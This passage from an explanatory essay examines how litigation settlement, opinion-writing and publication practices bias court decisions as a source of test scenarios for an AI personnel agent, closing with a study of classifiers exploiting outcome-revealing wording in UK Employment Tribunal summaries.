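A 50% win rate doesn't show that cases cluster near the legal standard, because it measures only how many cases fall on each side of the standard, not how far they are from it. For example, a personnel test could have 50 scenarios in which an employer dismisses a worker for taking leave that it had approved in writing, and 50 in which it dismisses a worker who missed seven shifts without any reason. Half of the dismissals would be unlawful, but none of the cases would be close to the standard.

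Litigation could produce a similar pattern. Klerman and colleagues describe an earlier model by Daniel Friedman and Donald Wittman in which plaintiffs win half of all trials, whether trials are cheap or expensive. Close cases are the most likely to reach court when trials are expensive, and extreme cases are the most likely when trials are cheap. Plaintiffs still win half of the extreme cases because those that strongly favour the plaintiff balance those that strongly favour the defendant.

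Close cases can also produce a lopsided win rate. Klerman and colleagues keep Priest and Klein's line of disputes but let one side make a single settlement offer that the other must accept or reject. If the plaintiff makes the offer, she settles nearly all the cases she is likely to lose, along with those she is very likely to win. The cases that go to trial are fairly close but tend to favour her, so she wins more than half of them. If the defendant makes the offer, the plaintiff wins fewer than half.

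To find out whether scenarios lie near the legal boundary, a test builder therefore has to compare their facts with the legal standard. Counting a set's labels does not show how difficult the set is.

### Close for the parties, easy for the agent

A case with facts close to the legal standard can still make an easy test scenario, because a reader of the opinion knows what the court found, which the parties did not know when they went to trial. In Klerman and Lee's restatement of the Priest-Klein model, both sides know the decision standard but go to trial because they are unsure of the facts, which the court then determines.

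Suppose a driver was doing 33 in a 30 zone. He believes he was doing 28, and the person he hit believes he was doing 38. The court hears an expert on the skid marks and finds that he was doing 33. The case was close for the parties, and the model explains why they went to trial. But if a test builder copies the facts from the opinion, the agent only has to notice that 33 is more than 30.

The same thing could happen to the packer. Suppose she had phoned her supervisor instead of texting him. She says she asked for leave to look after her mother in hospital, and he says she only told him she would be absent. The judge believes her. A scenario based on the judge's findings would include a clear request for family leave, and an agent that knew the statute should easily recognise it.

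In the original example, everyone can read the text message and knows the notice rule, but the two sides disagree about whether its wording satisfied the rule. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* calls this law-fact uncertainty and distinguishes it from uncertainty about the facts and uncertainty about the law. Giving the agent a complete account of the facts does not remove law-fact uncertainty.

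Legal uncertainty arises when it is unclear what the rule requires. Suppose the company's handbook tells employees to report family leave to the personnel office, and no court has decided whether telling a supervisor is enough. The parties could agree about what happened and still expect different rulings.

In the model, Lee and Klerman say, a party's error may come from misinterpreting the law or the facts, or from incomplete information about either. The condition for trial is the same whatever the source of the error, because it depends only on how likely each side thinks the plaintiff is to win. Two cases at the same point on the line may therefore be very different test scenarios, and knowing that both went to trial is not enough to tell them apart.

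The source of the uncertainty also affects how much a label can be trusted. If the only question was how fast the car was going, the label is right as long as the court found the correct speed, but if the question was what an unclear rule means, another judge might reasonably have ruled the other way. Cox (2023) observes that judges are sometimes unsure about the law and even about which theory of judging to apply, although agreement about the law is widespread and such doubts often do not change the result. The opinions a test builder collects may still contain disagreement, because people have more reason to go to court over unsettled questions.

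A ruling can also turn a hard question into an easy one. Once an appeals court has decided that telling a supervisor is enough, lower courts bound by that decision must follow it, and a company's lawyer can advise the personnel office accordingly. An agent tested after the ruling may have an answer that the company lacked when it dismissed the packer. If the scenario is set before the ruling, using the label means grading the agent against an interpretation that no court had yet adopted.

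Test builders can partly sort opinions by checking what the parties disagreed about. A grant of summary judgment is a sign that the case did not depend on disputed facts, but the court may have decided a difficult question of law or simply rejected a plainly weak claim. If a ruling depended on which witness the judge believed, a scenario built only from the facts as found is more likely to be easy.

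The test builder could recover some of the original difficulty by giving the agent the conflicting evidence instead. In the telephone version of the packer's case, the agent would see her account and the supervisor's denial, with the termination letters still due by five o'clock. Unlike the judge, the agent would not have heard either of them testify, so it could not reasonably be expected to know whom the judge would believe. It would be sensible for the agent to hold the packer's letter and ask a human manager to investigate.

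## How well has the Priest-Klein prediction held up?

There is good evidence that the disputes courts decide differ from the ones that settle, but much weaker evidence that the decided disputes lie near the legal boundary. Klerman and Lee write that the Priest-Klein model has largely been eclipsed by a theory in which one side knows more than the other. That theory also predicts that courts see an unrepresentative sample of disputes, but one tilted towards cases the better-informed side expects to win.

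### When one side knows more

The Priest-Klein model assumes that both parties make equally reliable guesses about the facts, but in many real disputes one party already knows them. An employer usually knows why it dismissed someone, while the worker can only infer the reason from what she saw. Economists call this asymmetric information. In Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model, one party knows the plaintiff's true chance of winning at trial, while the other knows only how that chance varies across similar disputes. The uninformed party makes a single settlement offer, which the informed party can accept or refuse.

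An example similar to one Steven Shavell published in 1996 shows how this affects which cases reach court. Damages are 100, and a trial costs each side 10. Half of the defendants have an 80% chance of losing at trial, and half have a 20% chance. Each defendant knows his own chance, but the plaintiff cannot tell which kind she is facing.

A defendant who will probably lose expects a trial to cost him 90, made up of an average of 80 in damages and 10 in his own costs, so he will pay any demand up to 90. One who will probably win expects a trial to cost him 30, so he will pay at most 30. The table shows what the plaintiff would receive on average, after paying for any trial.

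| What the plaintiff does | From a likely loser | From a likely winner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands 90 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Demands 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Takes everyone to trial | 70 | 10 | 40 |

The plaintiff does best by demanding 90. Defendants who are likely to lose pay it, and she takes the rest to court when they refuse, because even a weak claim is worth 10 to her after costs. Plaintiffs then win 20% of trials, although they would have won 50% if every dispute had gone to trial. The claims most likely to involve a violation all settle, so a test builder who collected the courts' decisions would find mostly lawful conduct.

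The pattern reverses if the plaintiff is the informed party and the defendant makes the offer. With the same figures, a plaintiff with a weak claim will accept 10 and one with a strong claim will insist on at least 70. The defendant pays least on average by offering 10. The weak claims settle and the strong ones go to trial. Plaintiffs win 80% of those trials, so the test builder would find mostly violations.

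Selection can also disappear when the mix of disputes changes. If fewer than a quarter of the defendants in the first example were likely to lose, the plaintiff would do better to demand 30, and every defendant would settle.

Shavell's "Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible" uses a two-group model. Gelbach explains that plaintiffs' win rate at trial in this model is the chance of success in the group that refuses to settle. If the likely winners in the example had a 40% chance of losing instead of 20%, plaintiffs would win 40% of trials. Keith Hylton had shown in 1993 that the better-informed side generally wins more often, and 50% has no special importance in either result.

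For a test builder, it matters more that clear cases can go to trial in these models. Bebchuk allowed for every possible chance of winning and found that, if defendants are the informed side, every dispute in which the plaintiff's chance is below a certain cutoff goes to trial. Klerman and colleagues point out that this includes cases the defendant is almost certain to win. The Priest-Klein model predicts that those cases are among the least likely to be tried.

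Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde let the informed party make the offer instead. A defendant with a good case will offer little, but one with a bad case may pretend to have a good one by offering equally little. To discourage this, the plaintiff refuses low offers more often than high ones. Klerman and Lee adapted the model to disputes that differ in the plaintiff's chance of winning. In Gelbach's restatement, the chance of a trial is:

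1 − exp(−(1 − q)/K)

In this model, if the two sides' combined trial costs are 20% of the damages, a defendant who is certain to lose always settles. A defendant with an 80% chance of losing goes to trial about 63% of the time, and one with a 20% chance does so about 98% of the time. Likely violations therefore become less common in court, but many still go to trial.

### When both sides know something

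Klerman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that only one side has relevant information. In their example, an employee sues for discrimination after losing her job. She knows more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer knows more about how her work compared with other people's. But each side knows something about both, and the employer can interview the supervisor. The two sides' estimates of the case will therefore differ but tend to rise and fall together, because both are judging the same events.

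Klerman and colleagues added explicit bargaining rules to the Priest-Klein model and replaced its least convincing assumptions about beliefs and hopeless claims. In most versions of the revised model, close cases are still the most likely to go to trial.

The exception arises when each party privately gives a figure to a third person. If the plaintiff's demand is no higher than the defendant's offer, they settle halfway between the two; otherwise they go to trial. If the parties have equal costs and bargain equally hard, close cases are the most likely to be tried. This need not hold if one party bargains more aggressively.

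The boundary prediction seems to depend on both parties having evidence about the same question, not just on each having some private information. In a 1994 model by Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, the plaintiff knows how large her losses are, the defendant knows how likely he is to be found liable, and the two are unrelated. Klerman and colleagues report that in this model, as in the one-sided models, the disputes in which the defendant is most likely to be liable are the most likely to settle.

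The packer's dispute over her text message fits that description. If she instead claimed that the company had used her absences as an excuse to get rid of her, the managers would know whether that was true, but she would not. The same dismissal could produce either kind of lawsuit, depending on what her lawyer alleged.

### Comparing settled disputes with tried ones

The most direct way to test these theories is to find out which side was right in disputes that settled. Researchers can rarely do this because settlements leave little information. Klerman and Lee think the best attempt is a 2007 study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, who had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Claims that involved an error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims that did not.

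At those rates, if half of all claims involved an error, only about 30% of trials would involve one. A test builder who used the trials to estimate how often patients' complaints are justified would get a figure that is much too low.

Asymmetric-information models predict this result if doctors know more than their patients about what went wrong. The result also fits the Priest-Klein model if doctors have more to lose, since a public finding of malpractice can damage a doctor's reputation. The two percentages do not show how close the tried claims were, because a claim without an error might have involved a debatable decision by the doctor or might have been baseless.

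No modern data set includes verdicts in cases that settled, but medieval English juries gave verdicts in some. Klerman, in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, a working paper that preceded a 2012 journal article, examined crimes prosecuted by the victims or their relatives. After 1239, royal judges usually sent the accused to a jury even if the prosecutor dropped the case or settled privately. The jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts already, so they could reach a verdict without the victim's help.

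In a 1247 case, a man named John challenged Ivo Quarel and some companions for fishing without permission. Ivo struck him on the head with a hatchet, and the group took him to Ivo's house and had him jailed as a thief. John and his attackers settled before the judges arrived, but the jury still found against the attackers. Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, which Klerman estimates at about $40,000 in 2011 money.

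The table gives the verdicts from 1239 to 1263. "Partly guilty" means the jury convicted the defendant of a lesser offence or of only some of the charges.

| How the prosecution ended | Cases | Innocent | Partly guilty | Guilty as charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 60 | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Tried | 123 | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Dropped | 57 | 74% | 5% | 21% |

Klerman and Lee's 2025 review evidently reverses the main figures by mistake, giving 82% guilty for the litigated cases and 37% for the settled ones. The working paper has them the other way round throughout, and the review later cites the study as an example of plaintiffs winning few trials. The mistake could lead a test builder to think that the trials preserved the clear violations, when settlement had removed many of them.

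The dropped cases show that plainly innocent defendants also tended to avoid a contested trial, in their case because their accusers gave up. Trials therefore had a more even mix of guilty and innocent defendants than settled or dropped cases did. The partly guilty verdicts are the nearest the study comes to evidence of how close the cases were. Klerman adapts the Priest-Klein model to include these verdicts and predicts that they will be more common among trials, because the parties may disagree about whether the defendant committed the full offence or a lesser one. They made up 30% of verdicts at trial and 8% of verdicts after a settlement.

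Missing records weaken these comparisons. Of the 128 cases known to have settled, 68 have no recorded verdict. The parties may have either settled or dropped another 100 cases. If the jury had acquitted in all 68, the share of settled defendants who were guilty as charged would fall to about 38%, almost the same as at trial. Klerman thinks this is unlikely because the clerks regularly recorded acquittals in dropped cases. Jurors might also have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt, but Klerman argues that they would have had good reason to do so only if guilty defendants were more likely to settle.

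The verdicts fit both theories so well that they cannot show which is right, a result Klerman finds "somewhat disappointing." Defendants had more at stake, because their fines went to the king rather than the victim, and they probably also knew more about what had happened.

His figures for theft show how misleading it can be to study only trials. Juries convicted 56% of theft defendants as charged, compared with 75% in settled cases, so the trials had shifted in the defendants' favour. Taken alone, the trial figure appears to contradict the Priest-Klein prediction that defendants with more at stake should win more than half of trials.

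In *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) found contrary evidence in New York's records of contingent-fee cases. They compared settlements with the damages awarded at trial, after multiplying the awards by plaintiffs' overall chance of winning. The two had almost the same average and distribution. One interpretation, they suggest, is that selection is small or nonexistent. Every existing model of litigation predicted some selection, so they developed a new one to explain the result.

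This is the strongest evidence against a selection effect, but it concerns the value of disputes rather than how clear they were. A $50,000 settlement might resolve a certain claim for $50,000 or an even chance of winning $100,000. Settlements of clear claims could therefore have the same distribution of values as trials of doubtful ones. Lawyers may also have done much of the selecting before anyone filed suit, by turning away weak cases.

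The finding about value does not seem to hold everywhere either. Klerman and Lee contrast it with Leandra Lederman's study of the US Tax Court, in which disputes over larger sums were more likely to go to trial. A test drawn from tax opinions might therefore include too many large disputes even if it had the right mix of lawful and unlawful conduct.

### Tests based on how often plaintiffs win

Because settled disputes are hard to observe, many researchers have checked only whether plaintiffs win half of trials, and nearly all have found that they do not. In one study of Japanese lawsuits over deaths in car crashes, for example, plaintiffs won about 80%. Klerman and Lee reply that such results do not refute Priest and Klein, because real litigation seldom meets the conditions for the 50% prediction.

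Joel Waldfogel found a better test in 1995. If Priest and Klein are right, plaintiffs' win rate should approach 50% as trials become rarer. If instead one side has better information, that side should win a growing share of the trials that remain. Waldfogel grouped US federal cases by judge and subject. Plaintiffs won close to half the trials in groups where only about 10% of cases were tried, but in groups where trials were common, they won anywhere from almost none to nearly all. In a later article, he found that win rates were also closer to 50% among cases that ended late in the process than among those that ended early.

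Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, ran a similar test on about half a million observations from Taiwan's civil courts. They found support for the convergence towards 50% and rejected the prediction that asymmetric information would push win rates away from it. Taiwan is a demanding test because Priest and Klein had American courts in mind. Fewer than a quarter of cases in Taiwan settle, and the parties have no equivalent of American discovery, in which each side can require the other to hand over evidence, so hidden information might be expected to matter more there.

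The researchers call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. They had to assume that the categories of cases they compared did not differ systematically in ways the data could not show, such as how much each side had at stake beyond the money. Their results are evidence only against models in which one side has all the private information. The Priest-Klein model can describe two parties who each have private information.

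Chang and Hubbard also discuss Wei Cui and Zhiyuan Wang's study of lawsuits against Chinese government agencies. Plaintiffs usually won less than half of decided cases, but they won more often where courts decided a smaller share of cases, which is again consistent with Priest and Klein.

In 1996, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller tried to explain why so many win rates differ from 50%. They compared types of case by which side had more at stake, whether one side had better information, and whether the parties disagreed about liability or only about the amount of damages. When the defendant had more at stake, plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8% lower, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant. Most of the other explanations, including asymmetric information, had more support. These results make it difficult to choose one theory for all types of case, even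 within one country.

Gelbach doubts that win rates can settle the question. He proves that a generalised Priest-Klein model can reproduce the results of any other model of litigation if stakes and costs may vary from case to case. Researchers could then explain any win rate they find with either theory. Chang and Hubbard agree that this is a serious criticism, and respond by ruling out such adjustments to stakes and costs before looking at the results.

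The Friedman-Wittman model shows that convergence towards 50% is only indirect evidence that the tried cases are close. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue's 1995 study of US employment discrimination suits is more relevant to a test builder. According to Chang and Hubbard, it found that the strongest and weakest suits were the most likely to settle, as the boundary prediction requires.

Laboratory experiments support parts of the mechanism. Linda Stanley and Don Coursey had volunteers bargain over simulated lawsuits and found that more of them settled when trials were expensive or when both sides could predict the result more precisely. But in an experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people overestimated the strength of their own side's case, and the size of this bias was a good predictor of whether they failed to settle. Such overconfidence could bring a fairly clear case to trial.

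### Can win rates show how the law has changed?

Siegelman and Donohue also compared recessions with better times, to test Priest and Klein's claim that nothing about the law or the quality of claims can be inferred from win rates. A worker who loses her job in a recession has more trouble finding another, so she has more reason to sue even if her claim is weak. If Priest and Klein were right, the weaker claims would settle and plaintiffs' win rate at trial would stay the same, but it fell. Klerman and Lee know of no other article that tests the hypothesis directly, but they note that many studies find differences in outcomes between judges, which should not appear if settlement fully offsets differences in how judges decide.

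Klerman and Lee defended inferences from litigated cases in 2014 by proving that plaintiffs' win rate should rise when the law becomes more favourable to them, provided that disputes are distributed in certain ways. In the Priest-Klein model, the distribution must be log-concave, as the normal distribution is.

Gelbach replies that a dispute's position on the line is an abstraction that nobody can measure, so it is unclear how to check whether the distribution is log-concave. He gives the example of a Student's t-distribution with 50 degrees of freedom. It looks almost identical to the normal curve on a graph, but it is not log-concave, so the proof does not apply to it.

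He also shows how a change that helps plaintiffs can lower their win rate when defendants are better informed. His example again uses damages of 100 and trial costs of 10 for each side. Of 30 defendants, ten have a 20% chance of losing, ten a 50% chance and ten an 80% chance. Plaintiffs do best by demanding 90, which the 80% group pays. The other 20 defendants go to trial, and plaintiffs win 35% of those cases.

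The law then becomes stricter, and eight of the ten defendants who had a 20% chance of losing now have a 50% chance. The 50% group has grown to 18, so plaintiffs do better by lowering their demand to 60, which everyone in that group and the 80% group will pay. Only two defendants still go to trial, each with a 20% chance of losing. Plaintiffs' win rate has fallen from 35% to 20% even though the law has moved in their favour.

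Klerman and Lee's proof excludes this example because it assumes that a change in the law increases the 80% group by at least as large a proportion as the 50% group. Gelbach objects that this comes close to assuming that selection does not matter. Klerman and Lee acknowledge the limitation and claim only that inferences may be possible, not that they are always safe. The recession study supports them insofar as the win rate did respond to the quality of claims, but it does not show that a researcher who saw only the win rate could have worked out why it changed.

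Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman documented a fall in plaintiffs' win rate in US federal courts from about 70% to about 30%. Law less favourable to plaintiffs could have caused this, but so could a change in the judges, the claims people file or the cases that settle. A test builder who drew scenarios from cases before and after the fall would get very different proportions of lawful and unlawful conduct, but could not conclude that defendants had begun to obey the law more often.

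### What a test builder can assume

The safest assumption is that decided cases are unrepresentative of disputes. Most of the studies support this, and even the New York result is consistent with settled and tried cases differing in how clear they are. There is less reason to assume that a collection of decisions consists mainly of boundary cases or always contains too few violations.

The likely direction of the bias depends partly on which party has better information. Decided cases should include too few violations when defendants know more, as doctors probably do in malpractice claims, and too many when plaintiffs know more. For example, a customer who says a product injured her may be the only person who knows whether she followed the instructions, and the manufacturer may settle the doubtful claims cheaply while the strongest go to trial. Boundary cases should be most over-represented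 when both parties have the same evidence but disagree about its legal meaning.

Researchers have tested these predictions directly in only a few fields. Unequal stakes can strengthen or offset the effect of unequal information. Discovery in US federal courts also gives a plaintiff access to much of what the defendant knows, so an informational advantage that shaped early settlements may have shrunk by trial.

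A single agent's work can include several of these situations. A test for the warehouse company's personnel agent might draw on disputes over whether a message gave enough notice and disputes over whether a manager had a discriminatory motive. Both sides have the message, but the manager knows the motive best. The notice cases may need additional clear examples of both lawful and unlawful dismissals, while the discrimination cases may mainly lack clear violations.

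## Which court decisions are missing from reported opinions?

Even when a dispute reaches a judge, she may rule without writing an opinion that a test builder could read. Suppose the packer's employer moves for summary judgment. The judge thinks the text message may have given enough notice, so she denies the motion in a one-line order, and the company settles a week later. The docket shows the order, but nobody who searches a database for rulings on family leave will find the case.

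Several people's choices determine whether a ruling becomes a reported opinion. The judge decides whether to write reasons, someone at the court decides whether to file them as an opinion, and legal database companies decide what to collect. Federal judges also decide which opinions to publish in the official reporters. The losing side decides whether to appeal, and an appeal may produce another opinion from a higher court. Most research on these choices concerns US federal courts.

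### How many lawsuits leave an opinion

In *Mapping the Iceberg*, Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020) measured how much of the courts' work each research source captures. They examined 2,316 lawsuits filed from 1997 to 2006 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. All of the suits appear in PACER, the federal courts' electronic docket system. About 10% produced an opinion in the commercial databases Westlaw or Lexis, and about 2% produced one in print.

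According to the dockets, the parties settled more than 80% of the suits. Among suits with an opinion, 60% to 65% settled, and among suits that went to appeal, under 10% did. A suit can have an opinion and still settle because judges often write opinions on motions partway through a case.

A suit that does not settle may also leave no opinion. At these rates, nearly 200 of every 1,000 suits would end without a settlement. About 100 of the 1,000 would have an opinion, and just under 40 of those 100 would be unsettled suits. Roughly four in five unsettled suits would therefore leave no opinion.

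Boyd and colleagues found much less distortion in rulings on dispositive motions, which can end a claim or a whole case. The outcomes in the databases were fairly representative of those on the dockets. A test builder could therefore use the databases to estimate how often judges dismiss the EEOC's claims, but not how often its lawsuits settle.

These results may not apply to other plaintiffs or to newer cases. The EEOC has its own lawyers and investigates complaints before it sues, so it probably brings fewer hopeless claims than private plaintiffs do. The suits are at least 20 years old, and the databases may now collect a larger share of rulings.

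### Which rulings judges explain

Judges explain few of their decisions in full. Hoffman, Izenman and Lidicker (2007), in *Docketology, District Courts, and Doctrine*, recorded every judicial action in about 1,000 trial court cases from four jurisdictions. Only 3% of the orders were fully reasoned. Many orders do little more than move a deadline, but even among those that applied the law to facts, only 17% were fully reasoned.

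Hoffman and colleagues estimate that, other things being equal, a judge is three times as likely to write an opinion on summary judgment as on a dispute about handing over evidence. This helps test builders, because summary judgment often depends on whether the defendant's conduct was lawful. Judges also wrote opinions more often in commercial cases and less often in tort cases and cases brought by prisoners, and opinion-writing habits varied by court.

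The researchers found that judges wrote more in cases that someone later appealed. They did not find that judges wrote more in interesting cases, or when they were new and hoping for promotion. They suggest, but have not proved, that judges write because they fear reversal. If so, opinions should be more common where the losing side has a serious argument, or simply has the money and determination to appeal.

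Two studies from the early 1980s found that trial judges were more likely to publish an opinion when they ended a case by granting a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment than when they let it continue by denying one. Defendants make most of these motions, so a collection with this bias would contain too many cases that the plaintiff lost. The packer's one-line order would be missing from it.

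The EEOC suits show little sign of this bias. But Reinert (2019), in *Measuring Selection Bias in Publicly Available Judicial Opinions*, studied motions to dismiss and found that Westlaw and Lexis over-represent certain types of decision, judicial district and case. Both findings can be right, because the EEOC sample has only one plaintiff and one area of law, so it cannot reveal differences between types of plaintiff or areas of law. A test builder who wants scenarios from several areas of law should probably give more weight to Reinert's finding.

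### How lawsuits with opinions differ from the rest

The title *Mapping the Iceberg* alludes to *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, a 1990 article by Siegelman and Donohue that compared lawsuits with and without opinions. The 1990 article covers 4,310 employment discrimination suits filed in the federal court in Chicago between 1972 and 1986. Of these, 867 (20%) had an opinion in Lexis. The share rose from 6% of suits filed in 1974 to 27% of those filed in 1986, perhaps because the law was becoming more complicated.

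Siegelman and Donohue then read the court files of 114 randomly chosen suits with opinions and 105 without.

| Characteristic | With an opinion | Without an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 35% | 68% |
| Class action, brought on behalf of a group | 13% | 2% |
| Appealed | 20% | 2% |
| Alleged age discrimination | 25% | 7% |
| Complained of a dismissal | 62% | 75% |
| Average award per plaintiff | $47,907 | $12,375 |
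| Average thickness of the file | 5.2 inches | 2.0 inches |

The suits with opinions were larger and more complicated, and they more often involved unsettled law. The age discrimination statute was fairly new and its meaning was still developing, while the Equal Pay Act was older and more settled. Equal Pay Act claims appeared in 7% of suits without opinions but only 1% of suits with opinions. The figures for awards are less reliable because they come from only 33 suits.

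The plaintiffs' jobs also differed between suits with and without opinions. Among plaintiffs whose jobs were known, machine operators and similar manual workers, probably the closest group to the packer, made up about a third of those in suits without opinions but only a sixth of those in suits with them. Managers and professionals were more common in suits with opinions. A personnel agent at a warehouse would therefore face more disputes with low-paid workers, and more ordinary dismissals, than one would expect from the opinions.

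These differences somewhat support the idea that opinions over-represent boundary cases, since unsettled law makes results harder to predict. But a case may have a thick file only because it had many plaintiffs and a lot of evidence. The opinion might also decide only whether the suit can go ahead as a class action, not whether the employer broke the law. A test builder could not use such an opinion to label the employer's conduct legal or illegal, however difficult the question was.

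Plaintiffs won 13% of the decided suits with opinions and 3% of those without. The difference could easily be due to chance, because plaintiffs won only one of the suits without opinions. A bias towards writing opinions for defendants' wins would tend to produce the opposite difference.

Location also affected how often a suit left an opinion. In random samples from seven federal districts, 30% of discrimination suits in the district that includes Manhattan left an opinion, compared with less than 6% in the districts that include Dallas, Atlanta and New Orleans. The researchers calculated that the New York district handled 22% of the civil cases in the seven districts but would supply 39% of the opinions. An agent built for a Texas employer might therefore be tested largely on New York judges' interpretations, even though federal courts in different regions can interpret the same statute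 differently.

### Reasoned decisions that databases miss

Databases can miss a decision even when the judge wrote reasons for it. In *Missing Decisions*, McAlister (2021) compared the number of cases that federal appeals courts reported deciding on the merits with the number in Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. Over twelve months, about 27% of some 34,000 decisions were missing from the databases. In some years, up to 40% were missing.

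Decisions appear to be missing mainly because of how courts label them. A federal statute requires courts to put their "written opinions" online, and the databases collect most of their material from the courts' free websites. If a court issues its decision as a "judgment" instead, the document may be available only through PACER. PACER charges by the page and has no keyword search, and the databases do not routinely pay to retrieve documents from it. Test builders could find the decision only if they already knew the case's name or number.

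McAlister gives the example of *Jones v. Gelb*. Antonio Jones, a prisoner, said that an officer had pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground with his arms and legs in restraints, shortly after knee surgery. In 2017, the federal appeals court in Boston ruled that a jury could find the officer had acted maliciously. The court relied on decisions from other regions, so its ruling arguably added to the law in its own region, but none of the three databases included it.

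According to official figures, that court did not reverse or send back the lower court's decision in any other state prisoner's appeal that year. Someone who searched a database for that year's rulings on the treatment of prisoners could have concluded that the prisoners always lost.

Most of the missing decisions are probably less useful than this one. The courts' count includes final orders that give no reasons, and these could not supply the facts for a scenario. But McAlister finds that the missing decisions appear to come disproportionately from appeals by people without lawyers, criminal defendants and noncitizens. An agent used by a prison or immigration agency would deal with many such people, and its testers would have fewer opinions to build scenarios from.

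### What appeals courts publish

Restricting a collection to published opinions removes far more. Brown, Ford and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Unpublished Unequal?* that federal appeals courts resolved more than 87% of appeals over five years with unpublished opinions. These opinions do not bind later courts and usually describe the facts and reasoning only briefly. Some are a single sentence, so a test builder who finds one in a database may still be unable to make a scenario from it.

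The practice of publishing only some opinions became formal in 1964, when the federal courts' national policy-making body told judges to publish only those "of general precedential value". Between 1960 and 2005, annual appeals rose from 3,899 to 65,418, while appeals court judgeships rose only from 68 to 167, so judges saved time by writing full opinions in only some cases.

Brown and colleagues studied more than 400,000 appeals from 2008 to 2018 to find out which led to published opinions. The categories in the table overlap.

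| Type of appeal | Share with a published opinion |
|---|---|
| Environmental cases | 59% |
| Civil suits that the US government had brought | 37.9% |
| All civil appeals | 17.4% |
| Immigration appeals | 6.3% |
| Cases about prison conditions | 6.1% |
| Prisoners' civil rights cases | 3.5% |
| Appeals by people without a lawyer | 2.1% |

The researchers do not claim that courts leave opinions unpublished because a party lacks a lawyer. People without lawyers may bring routine appeals more often, or present good arguments badly. Some of their cases also end when a court refuses permission to appeal. Courts rarely publish those refusals, but excluding them raises the publication rate for people without lawyers only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

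Publication probably favours boundary cases to some extent, because judges are supposed to leave routine matters unpublished. But Brown and colleagues mention that judges may also decide not to publish because they worry that a fully explained opinion would confuse the law or attract criticism, or because they agreed not to publish to get a colleague's vote. Some difficult cases therefore go unpublished too.

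Many researchers have nevertheless relied on published opinions alone. Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2020), in *The Problem of Data Bias*, report that the most commonly used academic collections of appeals court decisions contain only published opinions. They cite a review of 14 studies of how judges who sit together influence one another, and nine of those studies excluded unpublished decisions. Test builders who draw scenarios from an existing collection will miss whatever it excludes, even if they choose the scenarios at random.

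### Appeals and the Supreme Court

A losing side usually appeals only if it thinks it has a chance and can afford to continue. A company may appeal a small award if it expects many similar claims, while a worker who loses may be unable to pay a lawyer for another year. Appeals court opinions are therefore likely to over-represent uncertain questions and parties with money or a long-term interest in the law. The EEOC figures show how much appealed cases differ from ordinary litigation. Most of the agency's suits settled, but hardly any of the appealed ones did.

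The US Supreme Court selects most of its cases from the many that losing parties ask it to hear. During the twentieth century, it reversed the lower court in about 60% of the cases it heard, while the appeals courts reversed in about 30% of their published decisions. The justices might be more inclined to find mistakes, or they might choose cases they already suspect the lower court got wrong. The reversal rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

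Many scenarios in a test drawn from Supreme Court opinions would involve questions on which experienced judges had disagreed. Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023), in *The Law and NLP*, a review of research on language technology for law, point out that most legal disputes never reach the Supreme Court and that its reasoning is unlikely to be representative of lower courts. Appeals can also make labels wrong, because a trial judge's opinion can remain in a database after a higher court has reversed it, so a test builder needs to check each case's later history.

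### Facts told to support a result

Judges also select what goes into an opinion, because they have room for only part of the evidence. Mahari and colleagues argue that judges typically construct the story with an outcome in mind, so researchers should not treat the facts stated in an opinion as neutral.

Suppose two judges read the same evidence about the packer and rule differently. The judge who rules for her might begin with her mother's return to hospital and then quote the text message, while the judge who rules for the company might begin with the seven missed shifts and note that she neither asked for leave nor gave a return date in the text. Neither account contains a false statement, but each makes the case look further from the decision standard than it was.

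The judge's account can make a borderline case look clear, which can counteract the selection that Priest and Klein describe. The account may also omit facts that supported the losing side, so the problem is not limited to sentences that announce the result.

Procedural rules also affect how an opinion describes the facts. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a US judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. On summary judgment, she reads disputed evidence in favour of the side opposing the motion. The opinion's background section may therefore describe events that a trial would have shown never happened. This matters less for a scenario, which can be fictional, than for any claim that the scenario represents real conduct.

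### Do models exploit the way judges write?

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (July 2026), Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues tested whether models use clues in judges' accounts. They used 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. These judgments cover 33,158 claims, because one judgment often decides several, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%, and the rest ended in some other way.

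The models had to predict the result of each claim from a brief description of it and a short summary of the facts. Language models had written both from the tribunal's judgment, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the factual summary. The researchers trained classifiers (models that sort texts into categories) on 32,030 claims that a language model had labelled. They tested the classifiers on 1,128 claims that a human expert had labelled after reading the full judgments.

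The best classifiers scored up to 0.62 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, gives each type of outcome equal weight, and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Law PhD students who specialised in employment law and saw the same descriptions and summaries scored about 0.51. The language model DeepSeek scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five.

The classifiers' advantage over the law students does not show better legal reasoning. In 289 of the test claims, about a quarter, human reviewers found wording that gave away the result, openly or by implication. Almost all the standard classifiers did better on those claims than on the others. Watson and colleagues conclude that the models used this wording, although those claims may also have been easier in other ways.

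The researchers then looked inside a classifier that bases its predictions on 5,000 three-word phrases. DeepSeek picked out 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". The researchers changed the classifier's access to those phrases in three ways:

| What the classifier could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 0.561 |
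| All phrases in training, but no suspect phrases in the test | 0.609 |
| No suspect phrases in training or the test | 0.616 |

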